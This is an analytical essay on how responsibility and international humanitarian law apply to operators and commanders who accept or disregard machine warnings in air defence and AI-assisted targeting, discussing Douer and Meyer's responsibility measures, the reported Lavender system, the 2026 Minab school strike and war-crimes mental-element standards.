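Investigators usually have to explain a single event. In 2011, for instance, the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive and the heads of the trading division resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign after disregarding a warning that turned out to be true. They work through an invented case that fits the port operator well, but they don't answer the question for UBS, which would require the risk system's error rates.

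One object in five is a threat. The machine has a d' of 2 and the operator a d' of 1.5. The machine warns of a threat, the operator disregards the warning, and the object turns out to be a threat. To judge her decision, Douer and Meyer calculate the probability of a threat given the evidence she had.

The machine warns of 69% of threats and 7% of harmless objects. Among 1,000 objects, 200 of them threats, it gives 138 true warnings and 56 false ones, so about 71% of its warnings are right (72% before rounding the rates). The operator has also made her own observation, which is about 29 times as likely to come from a harmless object as from a threat. Given only that observation and the base rate, the probability of a threat would be about 1%. Given the warning alone, the odds of a threat are about 2.5 to 1. By Bayes' rule, adding her observation divides those odds by 29, which gives about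 0.09 to 1, a probability of 8%.

Whether 8% is high enough to fire depends on the payoffs. Douer and Meyer assign 10 points to either correct decision, −10 to acting against a harmless object and −20 to missing a threat. If p is the probability of a threat, firing and holding fire are equally good when:

10p − 10(1 − p) = −20p + 10(1 − p)

This simplifies to 50p = 20, so the break-even probability is 40%, and she should fire only above it. At 8%, the expected payoff is −8.4 for firing and 7.6 for holding fire. Her refusal was reasonable, although it turned out to be wrong, as 8 in every 100 such refusals would.

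Douer and Meyer attach two numbers to the decision, one of which is the operator's share of the information behind it. They calculate this share by comparing the combined estimate of 8% with the machine's 72% and the operator's own 1%, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. Since 8% is much closer to her estimate, her share is 79%, even though the machine is the better detector on average.

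The other number scores how reasonable the action was:

Reasonableness = e^(expected payoff of the action taken) / e^(expected payoff of the best action)

The best action always scores 1. Here that was holding fire, so the operator scores 1 despite the bad outcome.

Suppose instead that her camera had shown only fog, which is equally likely with a threat or a harmless object. The probability of a threat then stays at 72%, and the expected payoff is 4.4 for firing and −11.6 for holding fire. If she still holds fire, she scores e^−16, or about one ten-millionth. The warning, her choice and the presence of a threat are the same in both versions, so only her own observation makes the first refusal reasonable and the second unreasonable.

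### What the scores depend on

The reasonableness score depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If an investigator divides all the payoffs by ten, the break-even point is still 40% and firing is still the better choice in the fog. But the gap between the expected payoffs shrinks from 16 to 1.6, and the score for refusing rises from almost 0 to about 0.2. Dividing by 100 instead raises it to 0.85. A lawyer could therefore make the same refusal look either indefensible or nearly faultless by choosing the scale, without changing anything about the operator, the object or the relative importance of the two errors. An inquiry would be safer reporting the two probabilities, 72% and 40%, and leaving the score out.

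The relative sizes of the payoffs matter even more because they can change which action is best. Suppose that shooting at a harmless object loses 100 points instead of 10, since it may be an airliner. The break-even point rises to about 79%, and refusing at 72% becomes the right decision. Douer and Meyer note in their 2018 paper that the payoffs may reflect the values of the operator, the designers or the organisation that deploys the weapon. These values can differ, and whose should count cannot be settled mathematically. If a commander never told the crew how to weigh missing a missile against shooting down an airliner, an investigator who chooses the payoffs afterwards invents a standard that the operator never had.

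Investigators also need the machine's error rates. Given her contrary observation, the operator's refusal remains the better choice unless the machine's false-alarm rate is below about 0.9%, so this holds even if the assumed 7% is considerably too high. But armies usually keep the real rates secret. An inquiry should judge the operator by the rates she was given, and whoever supplied them by the real rates.

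The combined figure of 8% also assumes that her evidence was independent of the machine's. If she doubted the warning only because the object was slow, and the software's score already accounted for speed, the correct probability might still be close to 72%, which would make her refusal a mistake. Investigators can check this only if they know which data the classifier used, and even the manufacturer may find that hard to determine if the software learned its rules from examples.

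Another weakness of the entropy formula is that it counts any statistical association between the operator's choices and the machine's labels as the machine's influence. Suppose half of all objects are threats, and the operator and the machine each identify 90% of objects correctly, with independent errors. The operator has taped over the machine's display, so she never sees its labels. Her choices still match them 82% of the time, because both are usually right. The formula gives her a share of only 68%, although the machine had no effect on her. Douer and Meyer define the share as the human's *unique* contribution, and by that definition the result is correct, since the formula credits the machine with any information that both had. But a low share does not prove that the operator deferred to the machine, because both may simply have been accurate.

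Some high shares are equally misleading. The share measures how independent an operator's choices are of the machine's labels, so an operator who ignores the screen and decides by tossing a coin has a share of 100%. Independence is valuable only if the operator knows something the machine doesn't.

Finally, the share is an average over many decisions made under stable conditions. Learning and fatigue change how an operator responds, so a crew's share in its first week may differ greatly from its share after a year of false alarms. A single average for the year would hide this change from an inquiry. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at different times.

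### What a low share excuses

Douer and Meyer repeat other scholars' example of an operator in an isolated room who presses a button to authorise an attack every time a light comes on, knowing only that the light is on. Her share of the decision is zero by Douer and Meyer's formula. They warn that holding such an operator responsible could expose her to legal penalties and self-blame for an outcome she did little to create.

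An older measure, called the counterfactual pivotality model in the 2018 paper, gives the opposite result. A person's responsibility score is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other things about the event that would have to change before that person's action made the difference. The weapon would not have fired without the operator's button press, so N is 0 and the operator is fully responsible. If two operators had pressed buttons and either press would have been enough, N would be 1 for each operator and each would score 1/2.

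Both answers are right, because they concern different things. Each missile launch depends on the operator with the light, but she has no influence on which objects the weapon attacks. If the missile hits an airliner, her zero share is a good reason not to treat her as the source of the misidentification. But it doesn't show that she was free to keep pressing the button if she had learned that the light was unreliable. *Pivotality* also explains why someone might reasonably ask her to stop.

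A low share also does not excuse an operator who goes against the machine without a reason. In the fog, the operator's share of the information was zero because she could see nothing through the camera. If she obeyed a false warning, she could fairly say in her defense that the machine had supplied all the evidence, but she could not use that defense for disregarding a true warning, because the evidence supported firing and the refusal was entirely her own.

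An operator can also lower her share by neglecting her work. If she stops looking at the flight schedules and approves whatever the software labels hostile, her choices become perfectly predictable and her measured share falls to zero. An inquiry that took this as proof of innocence would reward her for not checking. The inquiry should compare her measured share with the share the model predicts for an attentive operator with the same equipment and enough time. If the predicted share is also near zero, as at the cheese factory, she had little to add, and punishing her would not change the next decision. If an attentive operator would have contributed 47% and she contributed 2%, she failed to do part of her job, though the cause may be the number of false alarms or an overlong shift.

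When the operator's share is low for good reason, the formula attributes the rest of the decision to the machine, which cannot be held responsible. The formula also cannot divide that remainder among the engineer who set the threshold, the tester who measured the error rates and the commander who chose to use the system. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) offers a framework that may handle this better. It represents a decision system as a network of causes and effects, treats changes to the system as actions that alter how it makes decisions, and discounts blame according to what the alternatives would have cost. For the port, an inquiry could then ask how many wrongful shots a second sensor would have prevented, and whether the commander could reasonably have been expected to pay for it.

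## What the law of armed conflict requires of someone who receives a warning

Under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, an inquiry would focus more on how carefully the operator made a decision than on her share in it. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. None of them mentions machine warnings, so lawyers have to work out how these general duties apply to an operator who receives one.

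| Article | What it requires | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects | Everyone conducting military operations |
| 57(2)(a) | Doing everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and choosing weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm | Those who plan or decide on an attack |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancelling or suspending an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that civilian harm would be excessive | Anyone with the power to stop it |
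| 50(1) | Treating a person as a civilian in case of doubt | The attacker |
| 52(3) | Presuming, in case of doubt, that a normally civilian object such as a house or school is not in military use | The attacker |
| 58 | Protecting civilians under one's own control from the dangers of military operations, as far as feasible | The side that controls the area |

"Feasible" usually means practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. The Protocol is less exact about aircraft in flight. Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, which the ICRC's 1987 commentary interprets as slightly less demanding than "feasible" precautions. But an expert manual on air warfare, completed at Harvard in 2009 and influential but not binding, applies the duty to verify to aircraft too. It lists evidence a crew might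 use, including radio replies, IFF codes, altitude, speed and air traffic information.

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them binding, still applies to all of them. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law includes the duties to verify targets, to suspend attacks and to protect one's own civilians. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) also considers it probable that the duty to verify is customary law, both in civil wars and in wars between states.

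States agree less about what the law requires in cases of doubt. The ICRC study has no separate rule on it. Until 2023, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This brought the US position closer to the Protocol, but the manual still allows a commander to act in good faith on the available information when some doubt remains. Britain, which is a party to the Protocol, accepts the presumption about people only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information, and says that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. Neither the Protocol nor either government gives a percentage, so it is unclear whether a 10%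 chance that a target is civilian counts as doubt.

### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge an attacker by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. In 1948, a US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly but mistakenly believed that Soviet troops were pursuing him. The judges assessed the situation as it had appeared to him. A later international tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, and added a more objective test based on what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. An honest belief is therefore not enough if the attacker ignored evidence he had.

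The duty to verify a target applies whatever the outcome. An operator may have complied with the law if she made every check she could and still hit an airliner. Skipping an easy check before firing is a failure to verify the target even if it turns out to be a missile, though a complaint is then unlikely.

A machine's warning is part of the information available to a commander. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that commanders have to base their decisions on their assessment of information "from all sources", which doesn't exclude software. It would be strange if a commander had to consider a tired lookout's report but could ignore a radar's. She doesn't have to be persuaded by the warning, but she has to give it the weight it deserves, which may be very little if the software has mislabelled airliners all week.

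Whether information was available is harder to judge. The Vincennes crew could have worked out from successive altitude readings that the airliner was climbing, and a court could fairly expect a trained crew to do that in three minutes. It could not fairly expect an operator with ten seconds left to find a protective warning four menus deep. But the people who designed the display and the training had years, so the same information may have been available to them.

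Whether a commander must also know the machine's error rate is disputed. The strongest reason for requiring it is that a commander who doesn't know the error rate can't tell how much weight to give a warning. At the port, the same red label is usually wrong on a quiet day but usually right during a raid. In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal researcher Natali Gbele argues that the duty to verify targets covers the reliability of any AI system that helps to select them. She draws on an older principle in the ICRC commentary, that a commander who relies on intelligence services must still assess the quality of their information. Wolf would begin by measuring how often a system proposes civilians as targets, because nobody can judge whether a further precaution is worthwhile without knowing this.

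However, a rule that required every operator to know a classifier's exact error rate would make nearly every use of one unlawful. Armies keep error rates secret, the rates change with the weather and the enemy's tactics, and few people can apply Bayes' rule while an object approaches at 250 metres a second. Soldiers have also always relied on equipment they could not evaluate; a gunner, for example, need not know the failure rate of a fuse.

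These objections are good reasons not to demand a number from the operator, but they don't excuse the people above her. Planners have months to measure the false-alarm rate and turn it into an instruction she can use, such as "in peacetime, most of these warnings are false, so make the radio call". If they know about a fault and don't tell her, she may be acting reasonably on false information, but they are not acting reasonably. If nobody measured the rate, we can't expect her to know it, but the state can hardly claim that its forces did everything feasible.

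### Accepting or disregarding a threat warning

The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so the duty to verify applies even when the operator fires at something that seems to be attacking her. How much she must check depends on the time available. On the quiet day, she has just enough time to call the aircraft and consult the flight schedules, and most warnings are false, so firing without those checks would probably be a breach. If two tracks turn red together during the raid, she cannot check the second before the deadline, so firing at it is much easier to justify.

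In veto mode, much of this judgement has to come earlier. A supervisor who has time to stop the weapon has a duty to suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is an airliner. If the weapon fires too quickly for that, the commander has to take care when choosing the mode. A commander who leaves the port battery in veto mode after a raid, when most unchecked shots would be at harmless objects, has probably chosen an unlawful method of attack before any particular track appears.

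If the harmless object belongs to the operator's own side, the rules on distinguishing civilians from military targets do not protect its crew. The Patriot crews who killed three allied airmen in 2003 may have broken orders or national military law, but mistaking an allied jet for a missile is not an attack on civilians. The same is true of the shootdowns of jets over the Red Sea and Kuwait.

Disregarding a true threat warning seldom breaches a duty to the enemy, because holding fire is not an attack. Any breach would normally be of a duty to the people the operator was supposed to protect. Article 58 covers civilians, so it gives no claim to soldiers at a base such as Tower 22, where US troops failed to shoot down an Iranian drone. Their own army's rules may still make inattention on watch an offence.

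Article 58 matters for the dockworkers at the port, but it binds the state, not the operator personally. It covers much more than shooting: the state should try to keep military objectives away from crowded areas and take other necessary precautions, which can include shelters and alarms. Suppose the battery's warning could have set off a siren in the harbour for the price of a cable, but nobody installed one. If the operator misses a true warning and nine dockworkers die in the open, the missing siren is a stronger ground for finding a breach than her inattention. Yet Article 58 requires states only to "endeavour" to do some of these things, and a government at war can usually point to other urgent uses for its money.

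The main exception to the rule about the enemy is that a state has duties towards enemies in its custody. The Third Geneva Convention requires that prisoners of war have the same access to air-raid shelters as local civilians and be able to enter them as soon as possible after an alarm. A camp commander who receives a true warning of a raid but leaves the prisoners locked in their huts may breach this duty.

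### Accepting or disregarding a protective warning

Accepting a protective warning rarely creates a legal problem, because IHL does not oblige anyone to attack a lawful target. If the warning is false and an enemy headquarters survives, the officer who held fire may have to explain the military consequences to his superiors, but wanting to avoid that is not a legal reason to risk hitting a hospital.

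Disregarding a protective warning is much more likely to be unlawful, though how much more depends partly on what the warning is about. Some warnings, like those in Palantir's Washington demonstration, concern civilian sites near the target. An ammunition store 200 metres from a clinic is still a military objective, but the clinic increases the expected civilian harm. The attacker may therefore have to use a smaller bomb, attack at a different hour, or not attack at all if the harm would be excessive. A warning that the target itself is a clinic calls into question whether the attack is lawful at all.

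Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be suspended when the civilian character of the target "becomes apparent". An officer who receives an unreliable warning still has to verify the target, even though the warning may not be enough to make its civilian character apparent. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian. The software warns about 16 of them, and wrongly about 98 of the 980 military ones. Only 14% of its warnings are right, so an officer who dismissed them all would be right about six times out of seven, but he would leave 16 civilian sites on the target list. If each check took one person an hour, a team of 15 could check all 114 flagged targets in one working day. It is hard to see how that could be infeasible for fixed buildings that will still be there the next day.

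If the target is a rocket launcher that will fire in two minutes, the officer does not have an hour. He must use whatever information he has, perhaps a live drone picture, and decide whether the remaining doubt is serious enough to stop him. He may reasonably go ahead despite a 14% warning if he has considered it. Dismissing the warning without reading it is harder to defend, because reading it would have taken seconds.

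### Self-defence and rules of engagement

Crews usually know these duties through their rules of engagement, the orders that set out when they may use force. These rules can be stricter than IHL but cannot authorise what it forbids. The 2005 US standing rules allow units to defend themselves against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force, though "imminent" need not mean immediate. A threat warning can be the main evidence of hostile intent, particularly if the crew has only seconds and cannot see the object.

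An approaching missile leaves a crew time for fewer checks, but self-defence does not exempt the crew from those it can still make. If the port operator's first screen labels a track hostile and her second matches it to an airliner, she cannot treat the first as decisive merely because it concerns her own safety. Under the British view, she may give real weight to the danger to herself when doubt remains. But both warnings are information available to her, and if she has time for a radio call, she should make it before she fires.

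Rules of engagement can also reverse the presumption. If Kevin Eyer is right, the Gettysburg's did so by requiring the crew to destroy anything it could not identify as friendly. Where there is no civil traffic, such an order mainly endangers friendly pilots. Near an open airport, it would make the lack of a military identification reply grounds for an attack, even though no airliner can give one. A crew under that order might have little choice, and the unlawful decision would be the order itself.

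Other rules depend on who the target is, regardless of what it is doing. Commanders may declare members of an enemy force hostile, which allows soldiers to attack them on sight after positive identification, without having to show an imminent threat. When a machine classifies people or aircraft as members of that force, the attack depends on that classification, and there is often no urgency to excuse a hurried check.

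### Verifying a target that software proposed

Wolf divides the process of verifying targets with decision-support systems into stages. He argues that the duty to do everything feasible applies to all of them, since carelessness at one stage can send the bomb to the wrong place despite careful work at the others. His main example is Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. The account comes from interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers that *+972 Magazine* published in April 2024. Israel disputes it, saying that its analysts verify targets independently, and Wolf does not assume that the account is accurate.

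Someone has to decide which classes of people or objects are lawful targets. Wolf calls this legal qualification, and he finds no sign that Lavender was used for it. People had apparently already decided that operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad could be attacked.

The next choice is the method of classification, such as analysts working by hand or with software. If the slower method would put fewer civilians on the list, choosing it is a possible precaution. Wolf sees no inherent reason why software should make more errors than people, so by the same reasoning the precaution may be to use software.

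Planners then choose the features by which they or the software will recognise a target. In a conventional war, a uniform is a good feature to use. When fighters don't wear uniforms, software can combine weak clues. Lavender's clues reportedly included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones or addresses often, none of which makes anyone a lawful target. The system reportedly gave nearly every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, and commanders set the score at which a person became a proposed target.

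That threshold involves the same trade-off as the one on the port's radar. In Wolf's example, 99% of the people who show every clue are real targets, but only half of the real targets show every clue. Lowering the threshold to 90% of the clues would catch more militants but also more civilians. Wolf treats the choice as a matter of feasibility, so commanders may weigh the targets they would miss against the civilians they would endanger. He reads "feasible" to mean that a precaution is compulsory when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. This makes the duty workable but leaves the attacker latitude, because the attacker estimates both quantities. A method that selects civilians at an extremely high rate, with no effective human correction, may still amount to an indiscriminate attack, however great the military disadvantage of the alternatives.

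Wolf uses "rate of false positives" in two senses that a lawyer should distinguish. He defines it as the share of non-targets whom a method wrongly marks, but in some of his examples it is the share of marked people who are not targets. A commander who hears only that the rate is 1% doesn't know which of these he is approving. In a population of 2.3 million, wrongly marking 1% of civilians would put about 23,000 of them on the list. If instead 1% of the people on a list of 30,000 were civilians, the list would include 300 civilians.

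At the classification stage, a person confirms or rejects what the software proposes. Wolf describes two ways to catch the software's mistakes. The reviewer can examine the same data and judge whether the result is plausible, which takes time, training and software that people can understand. Or the reviewer can check a feature that the software has not used. According to *+972*, at Lavender's peak reviewers checked only that the proposed target was male, which took about 20 seconds. The magazine's sources also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

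If that account is right, the check could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but it would pass every wrongly marked man, however carefully the officer carried it out. Article 57 requires feasible measures to verify that a target is a military objective, and being male is almost no evidence of that. Ten more minutes on each person might not reveal every mistake, but an army that already knew about a 10% error rate would need a good explanation for not giving the officer that time.

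Finally, someone has to find the person and confirm their identity. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted officers when a marked person came home. If that person's phone now belonged to a cousin, the system might follow the cousin, who could then be attacked even if the marked person had been classified correctly. Attacking people at home also endangers their families, which Wolf considers under the separate duty to minimise incidental harm.

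### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials say more than 150 people died, including about 120 children. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the Protocol, so customary law governs the strike.

The evidence that the building was a school is strong. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) found that the site had gained separate entrances by early 2016. Google Earth images show an outdoor play area as early as 2017. The school stood beside, or possibly within, a larger compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but its location did not make it a lawful target.

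How the school became a target is less certain, because the Pentagon had not released its investigation by mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of the public account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays that the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and that an analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but had recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

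A UN fact-finding mission gave a somewhat different account in September. It found that US forces had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying that intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts could be true, since an old label and a new tip can support each other, but nothing published so far reconciles them.

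US forces used AI in the campaign. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a speech that Palantir's Maven Smart System combined radar, satellite, drone and communications data into one picture, matched targets with the units best placed to strike them, and generated plans of attack. Völkerrechtsblog cites reports that Maven used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to analyse intelligence.

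The role of AI in this particular strike is an allegation, and there are several versions of it:

- No public evidence establishes that software chose the school by itself, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that people made the final decisions about what to attack.
- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited unnamed sources in March who attributed the mistake to people.
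- The officials who later spoke to Bloomberg blamed overreliance. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, they said that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.
- Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

If the officials are right, nobody disregarded a machine's protective warning at Minab. Staff took the absence of a warning from the software as an all-clear, though its maker says that checking the data was not its job. The only known protective warning came from the analyst and did not reach the people planning the strike.

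The presumption about schools in Article 52(3) would not have helped much, even as customary law, because it applies in case of doubt and a planner who trusts the database has no doubt. The duty to verify is meant to make him check. Völkerrechtsblog repeats an argument by the international lawyer Marko Milanovic that the military could have identified the school because journalists did so from open sources. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the journalists knew which building to examine, while the planners had more than 1,000 targets to strike in 24 hours. But checking them all would still have been possible. If comparing each target with a recent satellite image took half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 analysts working one eight-hour shift.

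The planners may not have had that shift, because the administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault. Military considerations affect what is feasible, and surprise can be an important one. But no attack was about to be launched from the building, and the United States had chosen the day and the number of targets. The duty to verify would require very little if a state could make verification infeasible simply by setting a faster schedule. Individual planners had less control over the pace, so criticism of it applies more strongly to those who ordered it.

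In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers mistook it for a Yugoslav military supply agency. Databases that should have revealed the error had an old address for the embassy. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal thought that neither the aircrew nor senior leaders should face criminal responsibility, because others had given them wrong information. By that reasoning, each person in such a chain may be able to blame the previous one. The same committee also described a duty to maintain an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence, and that duty is the better basis for criticising what happened at Minab.

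The UN mission went further, concluding that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, and that US forces had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. That is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would use, and the finding is not binding. The term "indiscriminate" is also open to argument, because indiscriminate attacks are typically ones that are not aimed at a specific military objective, and these missiles hit the building they were aimed at. "Failure to verify the target" describes the reported facts more directly. Criminal law determines whether recklessness is enough for a conviction.

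Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with the US strikes that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. The comparison suggests that AI did not create the problem. Völkerrechtsblog accepts that people misidentify targets without AI, but argues that software can spread an outdated entry faster and make it look more trustworthy. That is plausible, and the unreleased investigation may show whether it happened at Minab.

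### Whether better machines raise the standard of care

After the strike became public, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it, according to a source in a Bloomberg report cited by Hindustan Times. These flags are protective warnings, and if the tools work, an officer who approves a strike without consulting them may be in a worse legal position than one who approved the same strike in February.

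The argument for this is that what counts as "everything feasible" depends on the means people have. The committee on the Belgrade bombing wrote that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. Nobody would excuse a crew today for leaving its radar off and relying on binoculars. It would be similarly hard to justify skipping a ten-second check that finds most of the schools on a target list. Wolf's reasoning about the choice of method supports the same conclusion if the software can be shown to make fewer errors than the analysts.

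The precautions that are feasible for an army already depend on its equipment. An army with drones has to look at things that an army without them cannot see. Similarly, an army with the software could break the law by carrying out a strike that would be lawful for a poorer army without it. Critics can object that this would punish states for buying better equipment. A more serious worry is that a government might avoid buying a protective tool, or avoid measuring how well it works, so that nobody could later show what its officers should have known. Article 57(1) partly addresses this, because the constant care it requires is difficult to reconcile with deliberate ignorance, but no court has established that a state must acquire such a tool.

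A duty to consider the machine's warnings could also become a duty to obey them. The ICRC insists that people must make the legal judgements behind an attack, and an officer who has to follow every warning is no longer making those judgements. But the law can require an officer to read a protective warning, and to check the target when there is time, without requiring him to obey the warning. He would still be free to attack if a recent photograph showed soldiers loading rockets at what the software calls a clinic, and he could record his reason in a sentence.

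The case for heeding a threat warning is weaker. A crew may have a duty to use a more accurate threat detector before shooting at an unidentified track, because doing so could save an airliner. That does not imply a duty to fire when the detector labels the track hostile. An officer who holds fire because he distrusts the detector may fail in his military duty, but if he is wrong, he endangers his own side. Better detectors raise the standard of care for attacks mainly by requiring more restraint.

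Even a protective tool merits this status only if it gives few enough false warnings. In the invented list of 1,000 targets, the software warned wrongly about a tenth of the military ones, and checking all its warnings took 114 hours. Had it warned wrongly about half of them, the warnings about the same 16 civilian sites would have been among 506 in total. Officers under pressure would soon stop reading them, and a court would find it harder to call that unreasonable. An officer accused of ignoring a warning would be entitled to ask how many false ones he had received that week. An army that wants its officers to heed protective warnings therefore has to limit the false ones.

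## When an operator or commander can be punished

An officer who dismisses a protective warning without reading it may have broken IHL, but many breaches of IHL are not crimes. No war crime consists simply of failing to take precautions, as Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A court can treat such a failure as evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians, but it cannot convict him of the failure itself. To win a conviction for an unlawful attack, prosecutors have to prove what the accused did, whom he attacked and what he was thinking.

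### The act and the victims

The act is easiest to prove in approval mode, because somebody pressed a button. In veto mode the operator may have done nothing. Suppose the port operator sees on camera that the track is an airliner, has time to stop the battery, and lets it fire. She has breached her duty to suspend the attack, but according to Bo and colleagues, it is unsettled whether failing to stop an attack counts as committing one. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, states must act against grave breaches (the violations they must prosecute) that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so, and some national laws follow it. The states that negotiated the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), could not agree on a general rule about omissions and left it out, so the same inaction could be a crime in one court and not in another.

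The two treaties also differ on whether an attack must cause harm. The Protocol makes an attack on civilians a grave breach only if it kills or injures someone, while the Rome Statute requires only that the attack be directed at civilians. An officer who knowingly aims at a school with civilians inside and misses can therefore still be guilty under the Statute.

Which law applies also depends on who the victims are. Shooting down an allied jet by mistake is not an attack on civilians, and neither is disregarding a true threat warning, so anyone punished for either will almost always be punished under their own country's military law.

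### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

In an invented case, intelligence staff tell an officer that four fighters are sleeping in a farmhouse. Software that scans drone video puts the protective warning "civilians present: 70%" on his screen. He clicks "override" and approves the strike, which kills a family of six. There were no fighters. To keep the case simple, suppose everyone assumed that the house held either fighters or a family, not both.

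Whether he is guilty depends on what he thought and on which court tries him.

| What the officer thought | ICC | Courts that accept recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| It is a family, and he wants to kill them (direct intent) | Guilty | Guilty |
| It is almost certainly a family, but he fires anyway (indirect intent) | Guilty | Guilty |
| It may well be a family, and he takes the risk (recklessness) | Probably not guilty | Guilty, if nothing justified the risk |
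| It is fighters; he never considered a family, though he should have (negligence) | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| It is fighters; he checked carefully and was wrong | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The ICC's standard comes from Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". He knows of a circumstance if he is aware that it exists. Lawyers usually take the standard to include virtual certainty but not mere risk. In 2007, ICC judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga tried to include people who foresee a risk and accept it. The court's appeals judges rejected that reading in 2014. Bo and colleagues note that scholars still argue about the crime of attacking civilians, because its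 definition uses the word "intentionally", which might have a wider meaning.

Other tribunals have accepted a less demanding mental element than the ICC does. The Protocol requires that a grave breach be "wilful", and the judges who convicted Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo held that this includes recklessness but not negligence. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, trace the same view through later judgments of the Yugoslavia tribunal, a judgment of the Special Court for Sierra Leone and decades of ICRC commentary. They acknowledge that the case law is inconsistent, and the Yugoslavia tribunal itself rejected recklessness for one kind of murder charge, but they conclude that recklessness is enough for war crimes outside the Rome Statute. In their view, the ICC has a stricter test because it handles only the gravest crimes, and Article 10 of its statute leaves other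 international law unchanged. A national court can therefore convict someone whom the ICC would have to acquit.

Legal systems derived from Roman law have a concept close to recklessness called *dolus eventualis*. It usually requires that the person foresaw the harm and either accepted it or was indifferent to it. If the officer fired while hoping the family was away, a court in an English-speaking country might call him reckless, while a German court might ask whether he had accepted that he might kill them.

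### Mistake of fact

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes guilt only if it "negates the mental element required by the crime". If the officer honestly believed that fighters were in the house, he did not intend to attack civilians. Hathaway and Khan stress that under this standard the belief need not be reasonable. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller writes in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that even a grossly negligent belief prevents a conviction if it is honest. Unreasonableness still matters as evidence, because judges are less likely to accept that anyone sincerely held an absurd belief.

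A mistake is a weaker defence where recklessness is enough for guilt, because someone who believes that a house probably contains fighters can still know there is a serious chance it does not.

A false threat warning therefore helps an operator's legal defence. If the port operator shoots down an airliner that her screen labelled hostile, the label is evidence that she honestly took it for a missile. Her position is worse if her commander had told her that only 19% of such warnings were right on quiet days, because she knew the object was probably harmless. Telling crews about error rates helps them make better decisions, but it also makes it harder for them to plead ignorance.

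A mistake that defeats a war-crimes charge may not defeat a murder charge. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men of murdering the 298 people on Malaysia Airlines flight 17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014. The court thought the launcher's crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but found that they still intended to kill the people on board. The defendants could not claim combatant immunity, which protects lawful combatants, normally including regular soldiers, from ordinary criminal law when their violence complies with IHL.

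### Four questions about the 70% warning

To determine which row of the table applies to the officer, a court would have to examine what happened between the software's output and his decision, because his click on "override" is not enough to settle it.

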